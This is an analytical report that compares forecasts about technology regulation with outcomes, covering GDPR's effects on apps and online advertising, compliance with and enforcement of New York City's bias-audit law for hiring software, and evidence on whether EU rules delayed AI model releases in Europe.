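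One possible explanation for the spike in apps leaving the store is that Google was removing them. In 2017 it took down more than 700,000 apps for breaking its policies. Janßen and colleagues say that Google's campaigns came well before the GDPR deadline or long after it, while the spike came in the same quarter as the deadline. New apps also became about half as common in Apple's store, which Google does not control. That decline began before GDPR applied, in both stores. Developers may have been anticipating the law, as Janßen and colleagues argue, but the timing would also fit a market that was filling up.

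Evidence about which apps left is more persuasive. Of the apps that asked for access to sensitive information, such as contacts or location, 29.7% left within one quarter, compared with 15.6% of the others. In October 2019, Janßen and colleagues surveyed 650 German app developers. One in seven had removed an app because of the new requirements and costs, and one in eleven had decided not to launch an app they had already developed. Developers who had gone out of business could not answer, so the true shares were probably higher. It seems safe to say that GDPR closed many apps, but not that it closed all 1.1 million.

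Most of the apps that closed had few users, and together they accounted for about 3.3% of usage, so users lost little. The apps that developers never launched may have been a bigger loss, because nobody can tell in advance which new app will become popular. The number of new apps that went on to reach 100,000 installations fell by 40%, nearly as much as the total number of new apps did.

Janßen and colleagues calculate from the fall in new apps that GDPR would eventually reduce consumer surplus, the value users get from apps beyond what they pay, by 32%. Their model of how readily users switch between apps assumes that the missing apps would have been as good on average as the ones that arrived, and that GDPR caused the whole fall. If other causes contributed, the loss from GDPR is smaller.

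Apps also became somewhat less intrusive. About 50% of apps launched before GDPR asked for at least one sensitive permission, compared with 44% of those launched afterwards, although part of that change had begun earlier.

### Websites and targeted advertising

Targeted advertising shrank for a few months and then mostly recovered. Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg (2022), in *Privacy & market concentration*, scanned more than 27,000 popular websites 14 times between 23 May and early December 2018, using a connection that appeared to come from France. Each scan recorded which outside technology companies, or vendors, the site's code contacted. Vendors place advertisements, count visitors or host videos, and many receive personal data.

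The average site used 14.5 vendors just before the deadline and 12.4 a week later, a drop of 15%. The number had returned to its earlier level by the end of the year. The number of advertising vendors fell by 24% and was still 6% down in December.

GDPR affected foreign websites and sometimes foreign users too, so Johnson and colleagues had no clean comparison group and instead compared each site with itself before the deadline. That works well over a week, when little else changes, but less well over six months. Sites had been adding vendors at about 6% a year, which would have added roughly 3% by December even without the law. The simple average in December was 2.3% above the starting point, only slightly below that trend, so hardly any of the overall effect was left.

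People who predicted that GDPR would end targeted advertising assumed that websites would follow the law as regulators read it. Websites had a strong reason not to, because advertising prices fall by half when the buyer cannot recognise the user, according to research that Johnson and colleagues cite. Many sites loaded vendors' code before the visitor had agreed to anything, and most sites that did ask for consent made it easier to accept than to refuse. Regulators criticised the industry repeatedly but fined nobody for these practices until December 2020, when France fined Google €100 million and Amazon €35 million.

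Firms that used fewer vendors or asked for consent properly lost some business, though estimates differ widely. Clearcode reported that demand for advertising fell by 25% to 40% on some exchanges on the day of the deadline. Wang and colleagues found only a modest loss of advertising revenue at one large publisher, where most users gave consent. Estimates of the fall in visits to European websites range from almost nothing to 15%.

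Part of the disagreement is about measurement, because GDPR changed what researchers can see. Goldberg and colleagues, also in Johnson's review, used data from Adobe, whose software records visits and sales for many websites. Recorded visits and sales fell by about 12%. But people who refuse consent disappear from Adobe's records even if they still visit the site and buy things. Allowing for that, they could conclude only that the real fall was at least about 0.5%, so the recorded figures could overstate the damage more than twentyfold.

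### Small firms and the level playing field

Johnson's review supports the warning that GDPR would hurt small firms more than large ones. Six of the studies it covers found this effect, using data as varied as company accounts, online searches and venture deals. Koutroumpis and colleagues found that 12% fewer firms entered and 13% more left British industries under closer scrutiny from the data protection regulator, relative to other industries.

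Large companies gained partly for different reasons than people had predicted. Campbell and colleagues had expected them to gain because users would consent to them more readily. Johnson and colleagues found that the market for website vendors became 17% more concentrated in the week after the deadline, whether or not sites asked visitors for consent. Websites that cut vendors tended to keep the big ones, especially Google and Facebook, possibly because their products were better or because they looked safer legally.

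A year after the deadline, several advertising executives told MarTech's *GDPR* that the law had strengthened Google and Facebook. Johnny Ryan of Brave, which makes a privacy-focused web browser, disagreed, pointing out that the two companies' growth in Europe had slowed and that regulators had barely started. The later evidence partly supports Ryan. By the end of 2018, overall concentration had returned to its earlier level, although advertising remained 6.3% more concentrated. The largest fines eventually went to big technology companies.

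Firms did not face equal conditions within Europe either. Four studies found larger effects in countries where businesses considered the national regulator stricter. The strictness ratings come from a 2008 survey in which Germany and Sweden ranked strictest and Bulgaria and Greece most relaxed. The ratings are old, but they still predict how much firms changed.

Nobody seems to have checked whether the GDPR produced the €2.3 billion saving the Commission predicted. Buckley and colleagues found that studies published after 2018 still repeated benefits projected before the law applied. They interviewed 14 senior executives at six companies in Britain and Ireland, who described some gains, including more modern computer systems, better risk management and cleaner customer databases. The executives also described higher costs and more bureaucracy, and the small businesses found the law overwhelming.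 Six companies are too few to put a value on these gains and costs.

### The Brussels Effect

Foreign websites sometimes did more to comply than European ones, which was not among the predictions. In the scans by Johnson and colleagues, sites with a small share of European users cut more vendors than sites with mostly European users or sites with no European users, which the law does not cover.

Johnson and colleagues suspect that the cause is GDPR's maximum fine, which for large companies is 4% of worldwide revenue. For a large company that earns 5% of its revenue in Europe, that maximum equals 80% of its European revenue. For one that earns everything in Europe, it equals 4%. The first company risks far more relative to what it gains by tracking Europeans, so it has more reason to be careful. This is a conjecture, because the scans showed what sites did but not why.

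Peukert and colleagues looked at websites as an American visitor would see them, which shows whether sites applied their GDPR changes to everyone or only to Europeans. Sites based in the EU with a mostly European audience made the largest cuts in vendors for Americans too, presumably because running two versions was not worth the trouble, but these sites have few American visitors. Sites outside the EU with mostly non-European audiences changed very little for Americans. The Brussels Effect on online tracking outside Europe was therefore weak.

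GDPR's effect outside Europe looks stronger for apps. Janßen and colleagues found that apps that vanished from the store available to Germans had also vanished from stores aimed at other countries. A developer who decides that a small app isn't worth the legal risk in Europe may find it simplest to delete it everywhere. GDPR then affects people outside Europe by taking a product away from them, which is not what supporters of worldwide standards intended.

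Governments copied the law more readily. The number of countries with data privacy laws rose from 120 in 2017, the year before GDPR applied, to 162 by early 2023, according to figures in Johnson's review. Brazil, China and India have all passed laws since GDPR. The EU encourages this by letting personal data flow freely to countries whose protection it judges adequate, of which there were 14 by mid-2023. The prediction of worldwide adoption was right in direction, though most of the 162 countries had privacy laws before GDPR applied, and some of the later laws would probably have been passed anyway.

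GDPR still influences companies that make chatbots. *A Longitudinal Measurement of Privacy Policy Evolution for Large Language Models* (Tao, Pan and colleagues, 2025) covers 74 versions of privacy policies, along with supporting documents, from 11 AI companies in five countries. Five of the companies, including the Chinese company DeepSeek, name a "data controller", GDPR's term for whoever decides how personal data is used. Several changed "personal information" to "personal data", the European wording.

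Individual companies also made changes after pressure from regulators. A month after Italy temporarily banned ChatGPT in March 2023, OpenAI added an explanation of its legal grounds for using data. In August 2024, Ireland's regulator went to court over the use of Europeans' data to train xAI's chatbot, Grok, and xAI added a section for Europe nearly three months later. Tao and colleagues note that the timing matches but doesn't prove that the pressure caused the changes.

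Some of the same documents are evidence against a worldwide effect. OpenAI has a separate privacy policy for Europe, and xAI moved its European privacy rights into an addendum. Firms that write a European version can give Europeans rights that other users don't get. Vocabulary spread most easily, and privacy policies can't show whether the companies also changed how they handle data.

The AI Act, by contrast, had left "only faint traces". Mistral, a French company, was the only one of the 11 to mention it. Tao and colleagues quote a legal commentator who calls this the "Brussels Mirage". It is too early to conclude that the AI Act will have less influence abroad than GDPR. The documents run only to August 2025, when the Act's duties for general-purpose models began to apply, and a company would probably describe its response in technical documentation rather than in a privacy policy.

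## New York City's law on hiring algorithms

Outsiders can check compliance with Local Law 144 more easily than compliance with GDPR, because an employer that complies has to post a document on its website. Researchers could look for that document, whereas most of the evidence on GDPR compliance came from firms rating themselves.

The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) began enforcing the law on 5 July 2023. An employer or employment agency that uses an automated employment decision tool to screen people for jobs or promotions in the city must:

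- have an independent auditor test the tool for bias no more than a year before using it;
- post a summary of the results on its website;
- tell candidates about the tool ten business days before using it, and which qualifications and characteristics it assesses.

Candidates can ask for a different selection process, but the law does not require employers to offer one. Penalties run from $500 to $1,500 per violation per day. One violation a day at the top rate would cost $547,500 over a year, though Wright and colleagues note in *Null Compliance* that the law does not specify whether a violation means one tool, one job advertisement or one applicant.

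When software selects people, the auditor works out an impact ratio for each sex and racial group, and for combinations such as Hispanic women. The ratio is the group's selection rate divided by the rate of the group that the software selects most often. Gerchick and colleagues give this example:

1. 100 men and 100 women apply for a job, and the software advances 50 of the men and 40 of the women.
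2. The selection rates are 50 ÷ 100 = 0.5 for men and 40 ÷ 100 = 0.4 for women.
3. Men have the higher rate, so their impact ratio is 0.5 ÷ 0.5 = 1. For women it is 0.4 ÷ 0.5 = 0.8.

US federal agencies generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as evidence that a hiring method disadvantages a group, a rule of thumb called the four-fifths rule. The women's ratio in the example is exactly 0.8, and it would have been 0.78 if the software had advanced 39 of them. Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio. DCWP explains in its answers to employers' questions that the law requires no particular action after a poor result, although employers must still obey the laws against discrimination.

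### How the definition narrowed

DCWP had to decide when software "substantially assists or replaces" human judgement. It published a first draft of its rules in September 2022 and a second in December, according to the notice of the final rule from DCWP (2023), which came out in April 2023. Under the final rule, software counts only if the employer does at least one of these things:

- relies on its output alone;
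- gives its output more weight than any other criterion;
- uses its output to overrule a conclusion reached in another way, including by a person.

The first draft had said "overrule or modify". That wording would probably have covered an employer whose recruiter moves a candidate a few places down a list because of a low score but doesn't reject the candidate for it. The final rule dropped "or modify" and probably doesn't cover that employer.

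DCWP's drafts also narrowed the software the law covers by requiring that a computer at least partly choose the inputs and their importance. Credo AI, which sells software for managing AI risks, told the city that the definition would exclude a program that scores applications by matching keywords in a résumé to a job description, because nobody trains it on data.

### What people told the city to expect

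The expectation of broad compliance came mainly from the trade press and firms that sold audits. As Gerchick and colleagues recount, some news outlets also told readers when the law took effect that companies would have to prove their hiring software "isn't sexist or racist", though the law never required this.

People who had read the draft rules closely were often more sceptical. DCWP's *Comments Received by the Department of Consumer and Worker Protection* (2023) contains many of their letters, which are a good record of predictions because the writers had read nearly the final wording.

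| Date | Who | Prediction |
|---|---|---|
| 24 October 2022 | ADP, a payroll and personnel services company | Employers in other states might avoid New York City residents if the law's reach stays unclear |
| 13 January 2023 | New York Civil Liberties Union | An employer could use two tools with equal weight, and the rule would cover neither |
| 22 January 2023 | Sanford Heisler Sharp, a law firm for workers | Employers will describe every tool as one factor among many |
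| 23 January 2023 | Data & Society, a research institute | Very few employers have a system that would meet the definition |
| 23 January 2023 | BABL AI, an audit firm | Employers and vendors can claim exemption because recruiters also see other information |
| 23 January 2023 | US Chamber of Commerce | Businesses will consider fewer candidates and find it harder to hire qualified people |
| 23 January 2023 | BSA, a software trade association | Having to publish detailed results could put companies off thorough audits |
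| 23 January 2023 | Partnership for New York City, a business group | Outside audits will be "a boon" to people who call themselves auditors |

The sceptics based their arguments on how employers make decisions. Data & Society pointed out that most employers use software to filter or rank applicants and leave the final decision to a person, so the software is rarely the only factor. It also asked how anyone would measure whether a score has more weight than the other criteria. The wording seems to cover a score that counts for 20% of a decision if eight other factors count for 10% each. It seems not to cover either of two programs that count for 50% each, even though together they determine the whole decision.

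Credo AI added that very few organisations measure how much a score contributes to a decision. An employer could therefore say that human judgement came first, and a regulator would struggle to disprove it. Sanford Heisler Sharp also thought violations might be hard to uncover and even harder to prove, though it acknowledged that employers who misdescribed their tools would risk penalties.

Some of these commenters stood to gain from a wider definition. BABL AI sells audits, Credo AI sells compliance software, and Sanford Heisler Sharp represents workers who sue employers. But the civil liberties groups and researchers, who had no such business, made much the same argument.

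Business groups liked the narrower wording. BSA welcomed the removal of "or modify", and the US Chamber of Commerce wanted an even narrower rule that covered only employers who rely on software alone. They still wrote as if many of their members would have to comply. ADP asked for at least 180 days between the final rule and enforcement, and the Chamber asked for a year, but the city allowed about three months.

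Hardly any of these predictions had a number or a deadline. Rafael Espinal, a former City Council member who ran the Freelancers Union, came closest to making a testable one. He warned that if the city gave in to business interests, bias audits would become "an extremely rare requirement" that corporate lawyers could easily get around.

### What researchers found

Wright and colleagues started looking for audit reports a week after enforcement began. Within a month they had found 14 from employers and five from software vendors, which the law does not cover. Their main study ran from 24 October to 9 November 2023. The student investigators, from a communication course at Cornell University, acted as job seekers and spent up to 30 minutes on each employer's website and its LinkedIn and Indeed pages.

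Of the 391 employers, 267 had openings in New York City at the time. Those 267 had posted 14 audit reports and 12 notices to candidates. The other 124 had posted four reports and one notice. Only 11 employers had posted both documents.

The 18 reports may overstate how common audits were. The researchers drew their sample from employers that had hired Cornell graduates, the top 100 internship providers and 14 employers they already knew had posted audits. If the random draw kept those 14 at the same rate as the others, about 11 of the 18 reports came from them. Some would have been on the list anyway, so the share with audit reports among employers chosen without that knowledge was probably between 2% and 5%. The sample also over-represents professional jobs, and the results might differ for warehouses or shops.

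The search missed some documents too. Students could not see notices that employers send only after someone applies. They clicked through 17 to 19 pages on average in searches that often failed, and most of the documents they thought were audit reports were something else, such as diversity reports. The consumer organisation Consumer Reports emailed the employers for the researchers, and the replies led to two audit reports that the students had not found.

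### Why 18 of 391 is not a violation rate

The other 373 employers, or 95%, did not necessarily break the law, because nobody knows how many of the 391 it covered. If 100 of them used a covered tool, including all 18 that posted audits, 18% complied with the duty to publish. If only 20 used one, again including those 18, 90% complied.

Wright and colleagues list seven possible reasons for null compliance. Apart from having no such tool, deciding that its tool is exempt or keeping its audit private, an employer may:

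- use a tool without having heard of the law;
- still be looking for an auditor;
- send its notices by email or post;
- have put the documents where job seekers don't find them.

Some of the seven are violations and some are entirely lawful.

Some of the 18 employers that posted audits may have done so out of caution, even though the law did not apply to them. One included a long disclaimer saying that, in its opinion, its software was not an automated employment decision tool.

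The email replies are the best clue to the silent employers' thinking. Of the 26 employers that answered, 23 said the law did not apply to them. Two of the other three sent audit reports, and the third said it had stopped using these tools for jobs in New York City, though it used them elsewhere. This fits the warnings that employers would decide the law did not cover them, but it does not show how many of the 23 had hiring software. Employers that believed they were exempt may also have been more willing to reply than those that knew they were breaking the law.

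The one-in-26 figure is also about all the evidence for the prediction that companies would abandon their tools. No study has tested whether the law made hiring harder, as the US Chamber of Commerce predicted, or led employers elsewhere to avoid New Yorkers, as ADP feared. If most employers consider themselves exempt, both effects are probably small.

Gerchick and colleagues searched for longer and without a fixed sample, spending hundreds of hours over more than a year. By early November 2024 they had found 44 reports, covering 116 audits, from 31 organisations, including some vendors. About 2% of the Fortune 500, the largest American companies by revenue, had posted a report. An industry report found that more than 98% of those companies use software to track applicants, but such software doesn't always score people, so 98% is not the share of them that the law covers.

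The researchers found 25 audit reports for 2023 but 2024 follow-ups to only 13 of them. The law requires a new audit every year for a tool still in use, though some of the other 12 employers may have stopped using theirs.

The prediction that outside audits would be a boon to auditors looks wrong so far. Eleven audit firms produced the 44 reports in 16 months, and three of them, Holistic AI, DCI Consulting Group and BABL AI, accounted for more than half. Auditors may also have earned money from audits that employers never published.

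### What the published audits show

Wright and colleagues counted 386 impact ratios in 13 distinct early audit reports, and only nine were below 0.8. Gerchick and colleagues later found that 53% of audits had at least one ratio below 0.8. Part of the difference is that Wright's team counted ratios, while Gerchick's counted audits. An audit with 20 ratios, one of them low, counts toward the 53%, even though 95% of its ratios are 0.8 or higher. All the low ratios came from comparisons by race, or by race and sex together, rather than by sex alone.

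Some evidence suggests that employers with worse results kept them private. Auditors told Groves and colleagues that many of the tools on the market, perhaps most, fail the four-fifths rule. Several also had clients who paid for an audit and then declined to publish it. The auditors knew that the law covered these clients' tools, so the clients were breaking the law and their cases are not null compliance. Wright and colleagues also know of one employer that took down its audit before their study began. Archived copies show ratios below 0.8 for two groups.

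BSA had told the city that publishing exact ratios might discourage thorough audits. The auditors' accounts partly support that prediction, since their clients commissioned audits and then hid them. BSA proposed letting employers publish a general statement about bias instead of the ratios, which would have told applicants even less.

BSA was also right about missing data. It gave the example of an employer with 1,000 applicants, only 750 of whom disclose their race and sex, and warned that the results would be misleading. In 83% of the audits that Gerchick and colleagues collected, some applicants' race or sex was missing, and several audits had that data for well under half of their applicants.

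Suppose the earlier example also included 20 applicants whose sex nobody recorded. If all 20 were women and the software rejected them, the women's selection rate would be 40 ÷ 120 = 0.33 and their impact ratio 0.67. If the software instead advanced all 20, the rate would be 60 ÷ 120 = 0.5 and the ratio 1. The true ratio behind the published 0.8 could therefore be anywhere from 0.67 to 1.

Gerchick and colleagues did this calculation for every audit that gave the number of missing applicants. In the worst case, where all the missing applicants belong to a single group, 70% of the impact ratios could be below 0.8, but this is unlikely. When they assumed instead that the missing applicants had the same mix of groups as the known ones, the figure fell to 28%.

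The measure for software that gives scores has a different weakness. The auditor calculates the share of each group that scores above the median. The Society for Industrial and Organizational Psychology, whose members design and test hiring methods, objected in its comments that employers don't hire everyone above the median. Suppose 50 of 100 men and 50 of 100 women score above the median, so the impact ratio is 1. If the employer interviews only the top 20 scorers, and 15 of them are men, the women's selection rate is a third of the men's (0.05 ÷ 0.15 ≈ 0.33), but the audit would not show it.

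A few audits had little connection with real applicants. Employers may use test data when they have too little of their own, and 16% of the reports did so. One auditor generated fake applicants' scores with a random number function, which would show no real difference between groups however biased the software was.

Jacob Metcalf, who co-wrote the interview study with Groves, had earlier signed Data & Society's letter commenting on the draft rules. Other Data & Society researchers worked on *Null Compliance*, and Gerchick works for the American Civil Liberties Union, whose New York affiliate had warned the city about the definition. These ties might have affected which problems the researchers emphasised. They are less likely to have affected the counts, because both teams published their data and Wright and colleagues asked employers to correct any errors.

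### Why so few audits appeared

The law makes it easy for employers to publish nothing, partly because each employer decides whether the law applies to it. Two employers with identical software can therefore have different duties. Employers do not have to file their reasoning with the city, and the law has no formal procedure for challenging their decisions. Some companies' websites told applicants that they did not rely solely on automated tools, but that is not enough for an exemption, because a tool can still be the most important of several factors.

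An employer's lawyer can therefore lawfully advise the client to make sure that a person has the decisive role and to keep a record of it, which costs very little. DLA Piper recommends that employers list all their hiring software and analyse how they weigh each tool's output in practice, to establish whether the law covers it. That is sensible advice for an employer that wants to comply, and one that wants to avoid being covered would start with the same exercise.

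An employer may fall outside the law because it has really stopped letting a score decide who gets an interview. The software then has less power over applicants, and Wright and colleagues accept that the exemption may encourage this change. But outsiders cannot tell that employer from one whose recruiters approve whatever the software suggests. The Center for Democracy & Technology, a digital rights group, had warned in its letter to the city that recruiters might "rubber-stamp" a tool's recommendations.

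Publishing an audit is also risky, because it can become evidence in a federal discrimination case, and no federal body has promised to protect employers that publish audits under a local law. Wright and colleagues argue that a federal case can cost much more than the city's penalties. However, the settlement they cite, in a case about software that automatically rejected older applicants, was for $365,000, which is less than the city's theoretical maximum of $547,500 for one year. The difference in the chance of paying may matter more. If an employer thinks there is a 1% chance of paying the city's maximum, the expected cost is about $5,500. When Gerchick and colleagues finished their study, they knew of no action the city had taken to enforce the law.

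Third, enforcement depends on complaints from people who can't see the violation. Applicants rarely know whether software scored them, and they never see how much weight a recruiter gave the score. They cannot sue under this law. The city keeps no public register of audits, so an applicant who finds no audit on a company's website cannot check anywhere else.

These features make it hard to tell how much of the shortfall each prediction explains. The sceptics thought the narrow definition would let employers avoid the law, and BSA thought that publication would deter them from auditing. Some employers may have ignored the law because nobody was enforcing it. In all three cases, the employer's website would show no audit. To tell them apart, a researcher would need to see employers' internal records, or study a similar city whose law had a wider definition. The sceptics were right that audits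 would be rare, and the 23 replies support their explanation, but restoring "or modify" might not have changed much.

Since 1 January 2026, Illinois has required employers to give notice when they use AI in employment decisions and has prohibited using it in a discriminatory way, according to the Washington Legal Foundation (2026). Illinois therefore makes discriminatory outcomes unlawful, whereas New York City's law requires employers to report outcomes.

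### The State Comptroller's audit

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller's office, which audits state and local government, published a review of how DCWP had enforced the law from July 2023 to June 2025. Two firms with an interest in the subject have described the review, and their accounts agree on the main findings. One is DLA Piper, which advises employers. The other is DCI Consulting Group, which sells bias audits and produced a fifth of the reports in Gerchick and colleagues' collection. Timko and Schmidt wrote DCI's account, *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*.

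DCWP had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance. The state's auditors reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential violations, which concerned the quality and independence of the companies' audits, the data and methods, and how the companies posted the results. Because these violations are only potential and one company could have several, the count does not mean that 17 of the 32 companies broke the law.

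DCWP took the 32 companies it reviewed from lists that the Cornell researchers and the American Civil Liberties Union had published of employers with audits on their websites. These were the employers most willing to comply, so the review could not have found a company that used a covered tool and had published nothing, which is the violation that worried the sceptics most.

Complaints could not fill that gap because few reached the department. The state's auditors called 311, the city's general help line, to report problems with hiring software, and 75% of their calls were misdirected. One caller was told to complain to the employer that had allegedly broken the law. The department's website did not explain how to complain about hiring software, and records of complaints were incomplete. A compliance vendor's article, *NYC Local Law 144 Enforcement Is Ramping Up in 2026*, reports two complaints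 in two years. Timko and Schmidt write only that the volume was "extremely low" and that the department had not looked into why.

DCWP had also made little use of its existing enforcement resources. It did not follow its own written procedure for investigations, consult the city's technology office about the audits it reviewed, or routinely check whether employers had renewed their audits each year.

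Accounts differ on how much more DCWP could have done. Wright and colleagues write that the law gives the department no power to investigate proactively. According to Timko and Schmidt, the state's auditors concluded that the law allows proactive enforcement but that the department rarely attempts it. If the auditors are right, the weak enforcement was largely a choice, and a forecaster who had read only the text of the law would have missed it.

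DCWP replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and that it relied on complaints because its resources were limited. The first claim is weak, because a department that reviews only companies with published audits and receives almost no complaints would see little evidence of non-compliance even if it were widespread.

The department accepted 10 of the 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It promised clearer instructions for complaints, better training and record-keeping, more help from the technology office, checks on annual renewals, interviews with employers, and demonstrations of their tools. It declined to study why complaints were so few, to set up a process for finding violations without a complaint, or to fully investigate the potential violations that the state's auditors had found. The changes should improve how the city handles the cases it hears about,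 but they do much less about employers that publish nothing.

### What the city has done in 2026

DLA Piper and the vendor both predicted tougher enforcement after the Comptroller's audit. The vendor's article forecast "more investigations, less patience, and real penalties". Official sources have not yet confirmed this.

In late August 2026, DCWP's page *Automated Employment Decision Tools (AEDT)* announced no penalties and no amendment to the rule, so claims on vendors' websites that the rule has changed need a better source. The page still listed 5 July 2023 as a future start date for enforcement, and the latest events it listed were meetings in May 2023. It explained what people can report, such as a missing audit or notice, and linked to an online form. If the city added the explanation and form after the state auditors' review, they would address one of the auditors' criticisms.

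The New York City Council's Local Law 25 of 2026, *A Local Law to conduct a study and publish a report*, requires a study of how algorithmic tools and automated employment decision tools affect employees. If the study obtains records from employers, it could show how many of them use such software and how many consider themselves exempt. The searches of employers' websites could not establish either number.

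## The EU AI Act and warnings that AI companies would leave Europe

Many people who misjudged New York City's hiring law expected too much compliance. The best-known warnings about the EU AI Act were instead that AI companies would stop serving Europeans. A chatbot company can threaten this more plausibly than an employer can, because it can block a whole country from its website without closing an office.

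Sam Altman warned on 24 May 2023 that OpenAI might leave Europe, but he took the warning back two days later. The Act was still a draft then, and the EU adopted it about a year later. If OpenAI had already worked out that it could not comply, two days would not have changed that, so the warning looks more like pressure on the people writing the law than a plan to leave.

Two later versions of the warning were vaguer, with no numbers or dates. Wharton's *Developments in Accountable AI* mentions the risk that burdensome EU rules could drive developers elsewhere. *To Build or Not to Build?* (2026), a paper on why organisations abandon AI systems or never develop them, uses the term "regulatory flight" for firms that choose not to develop technology in regions with stricter rules. It adds that a firm may drop a system because the AI Act bans it, or because the Act classifies it as high-risk and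 the firm does not want the extra duties.

"Leaving" can also mean several things. A company could close a service that Europeans already use, which is what Altman's warning implied. It could keep that service but launch new products in Europe later than elsewhere, or not at all. Or it could move its developers out of Europe and keep selling there. Most of the available evidence is about new products.

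A commentary in Fortune (2025) treated late launches of AI products as a troubling trend for Europe and blamed European law for all the delays. Its newest example was Sora, OpenAI's video generator, which had launched in late 2024 but not in the EU or the UK. It also listed Google's Gemini, Meta's AI assistant, Microsoft's Copilot and Apple's AI features.

Two months earlier the law firm Taylor Wessing (2024) had made a milder forecast. It expected European consumers to wait a little longer for some AI products, and thought the rules might even help technology businesses in the long run. It linked Meta to GDPR, OpenAI to the AI Act, and Apple to the Digital Markets Act (DMA), which stops the largest technology platforms from shutting out rivals.

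Taylor Wessing's link between OpenAI and the AI Act should be treated with some caution, because none of the Act's duties applied until February 2025. A company can hold a product back before a deadline, as some app developers may have done before GDPR. But in 2024 a company could also give the new law as its reason when no regulator was in a position to contradict it.

### Italy's ban on ChatGPT

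Italy temporarily banned ChatGPT in March 2023, before Altman spoke and while the AI Act was still a draft. The dispute was about personal data, so the relevant law was GDPR. A month later, OpenAI added the explanation of its legal grounds that Tao and colleagues found in its privacy policy. The ban ended and ChatGPT stayed in Italy.

If the ban prompted that edit, it was a small concession compared with losing access to a country of nearly 60 million people. Every other EU country enforces the same regulation and could also have banned ChatGPT.

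A forecast that strict rules would deprive Europeans of chatbots would have looked right in the first days of Italy's ban and wrong by the end of 2023. One ban is a small sample, but OpenAI responded to an actual order by making changes and restoring its service, whereas two months after the ban its chief executive was talking about leaving over rules that had not yet been adopted.

### How often AI models reach Europe late

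The broadest evidence comes from *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK*, a paper by the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research organisation. GovAI's researchers collected 375 releases of large language models by Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic between June 2018 and May 2026, and checked whether each reached the EU and the UK later than the United States, or not at all.

| | EU | UK |
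|---|---|---|
| Share of all releases that came late or never | 11% | 7% |
| Share of Meta's releases that came late or never | about 26% | about 15% |
| Delay in getting the highest-ranked model of the day | 71 days, once | None |

Nearly nine in ten models became available in the EU and the US at the same time. Of the four companies, Meta had the highest share of models that did not, so the average for the other three must be below 11%.

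The ranking in the last row is the Epoch Capabilities Index, which the research group Epoch AI compiles from models' benchmark results. The late model was Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus, which became available in the company's web app ten weeks later in the EU than in the US. European software developers could use it from the first day through the API, which lets other programs call the model. The web app's delay seems to have been related to selling to consumers, since the model was already on the European market.

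GovAI looked into the causes of 68 late or missing releases. That is 18% of 375, which matches neither percentage in the table, probably because GovAI counted the EU and the UK separately. If 41 releases were late or missing in the EU and 27 in the UK, the shares would round to 11% and 7% and the cases would add up to 68. A model that was late in both places would then count twice, so the number of different models would be between 41 and 68. It is probably nearer 41, because the EU and the UK have similar data protection laws, so a company that delays a model in one has reason to delay it in the other.

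For each case the researchers used public sources to judge the most likely main reason:

- Regulation was the main cause in 56 cases (82%).
- Something else was the main cause in nine (13%), such as a shortage of computing capacity, missing language support or an unfinished product.
- That leaves three cases without an identified cause.

Regulation was probably the main reason that about 8% to 11% of the 375 models reached the EU late or not at all. The share is a range because GovAI does not split the 56 regulatory cases between the EU and Britain. The lower figure assumes that all 27 British cases were regulatory, which leaves 29 in the EU, and the higher figure assumes that all 41 EU cases were.

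Data protection law was the main regulatory barrier to releasing LLMs in Europe, especially where a company had trained a model on personal data. Models that handle images, audio or live video faced more obstacles than those that handle only text. GovAI found no strong evidence that the AI Act, or any law other than data protection, had caused a delay. Markeviciute reports in *Data protection rules slow LLM rollout in Europe, study says* that John Lidiard, one of the researchers, also named GDPR as the primary cause.

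The UK kept a nearly identical version of GDPR after leaving the EU, but the two had different rates, so the text of the law cannot be the whole explanation. GovAI thinks EU regulators enforced the law more aggressively and took longer to explain how it applies to language models. The AI Act is another difference, since it does not apply in the UK, but it can hardly explain the gap over the whole eight years because the EU adopted it in the sixth.

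Late and missing releases became less common over time. GovAI suggests this was because the companies had turned from research groups into businesses with proper legal departments and more reason to sell everywhere, and because regulators had clarified what data protection law requires. In the first five months of 2026, no public release came late to the EU or the UK.

Five months without a delayed EU release could still be partly luck. The companies averaged about four releases a month over the whole period (375 ÷ 96), or roughly 20 in five months. If each release had an independent 11% chance of reaching the EU late, the chance of no delays among 20 would be about one in ten (0.89²⁰ ≈ 0.10). Among 40, it would be about one in a hundred. Companies release models more often now than in 2018, so the improvement is probably real.

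The companies did restrict some models in 2026, but for reasons other than the EU AI Act. They released a few, including Anthropic's Claude Mythos and OpenAI's GPT 5.5 Cyber, only to selected organisations. US export controls then led Anthropic to withdraw Mythos, as well as Claude Fable, which had been widely available. GovAI concludes that American national security policy may now limit Europeans' access to AI models more than European regulation does.

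### Weaknesses in the evidence on models

The 82% figure is based on public sources, and much of that information comes from the companies themselves. A company that delays a model has a reason to blame the regulator, since an unclear law is a less embarrassing explanation than a shortage of chips. GovAI calls its attributions tentative and says regulation was the main cause in these cases, though not necessarily the only one. The figure could also be too low, because some companies give no reason for a delay.

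The baseline is the United States, where all four companies are based. Companies often launch at home first, and some of the nine non-regulatory cases show why. A comparison with Canada, Japan or Australia would show how long launches normally take to reach a rich country outside the EU. Britain is a partial substitute, but its data protection rules are similar to the EU's, so comparing the two cannot show what would have happened without them.

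The 11% also combines models that reached Europe late with models that never did, and only the missing ones are relevant to a prediction of withdrawal. It gives a company's best model and a minor update equal weight. The researchers could not count models that companies decided not to build because of European law, since those would be missing from the American list too. The method would therefore miss most of the flight described in *To Build or Not to Build?*.

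The AI Act's duties for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, so GovAI's data cover about ten months under them. The AI Office, the European Commission unit that supervises these models, could not enforce the duties until August 2026. New York City's experience suggests that firms may respond very differently to a rule that nobody enforces. GovAI's result is good evidence that the Act had not yet caused many delays, but enforcement could change that.

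Some press coverage claimed more than the study found. Markeviciute opens by attributing the whole 11% to data protection rules and says they are "stalling AI adoption". But some of those releases were late for other reasons, and GovAI counted releases, not how many Europeans use AI.

### Siri AI on European iPhones

An AI model can be available in Europe even when the products people want to use it in are not. On 8 June 2026 Apple introduced Siri AI, a new version of its voice assistant that works like a chatbot and can act inside other apps. Apple announced in *Due to DMA, Siri AI delayed in EU for iOS 27* (2026) that iPhones and iPads in the EU would not get it with that autumn's software. Watches in the EU would not get it either, because Siri AI on a watch needs a paired iPhone that has it.

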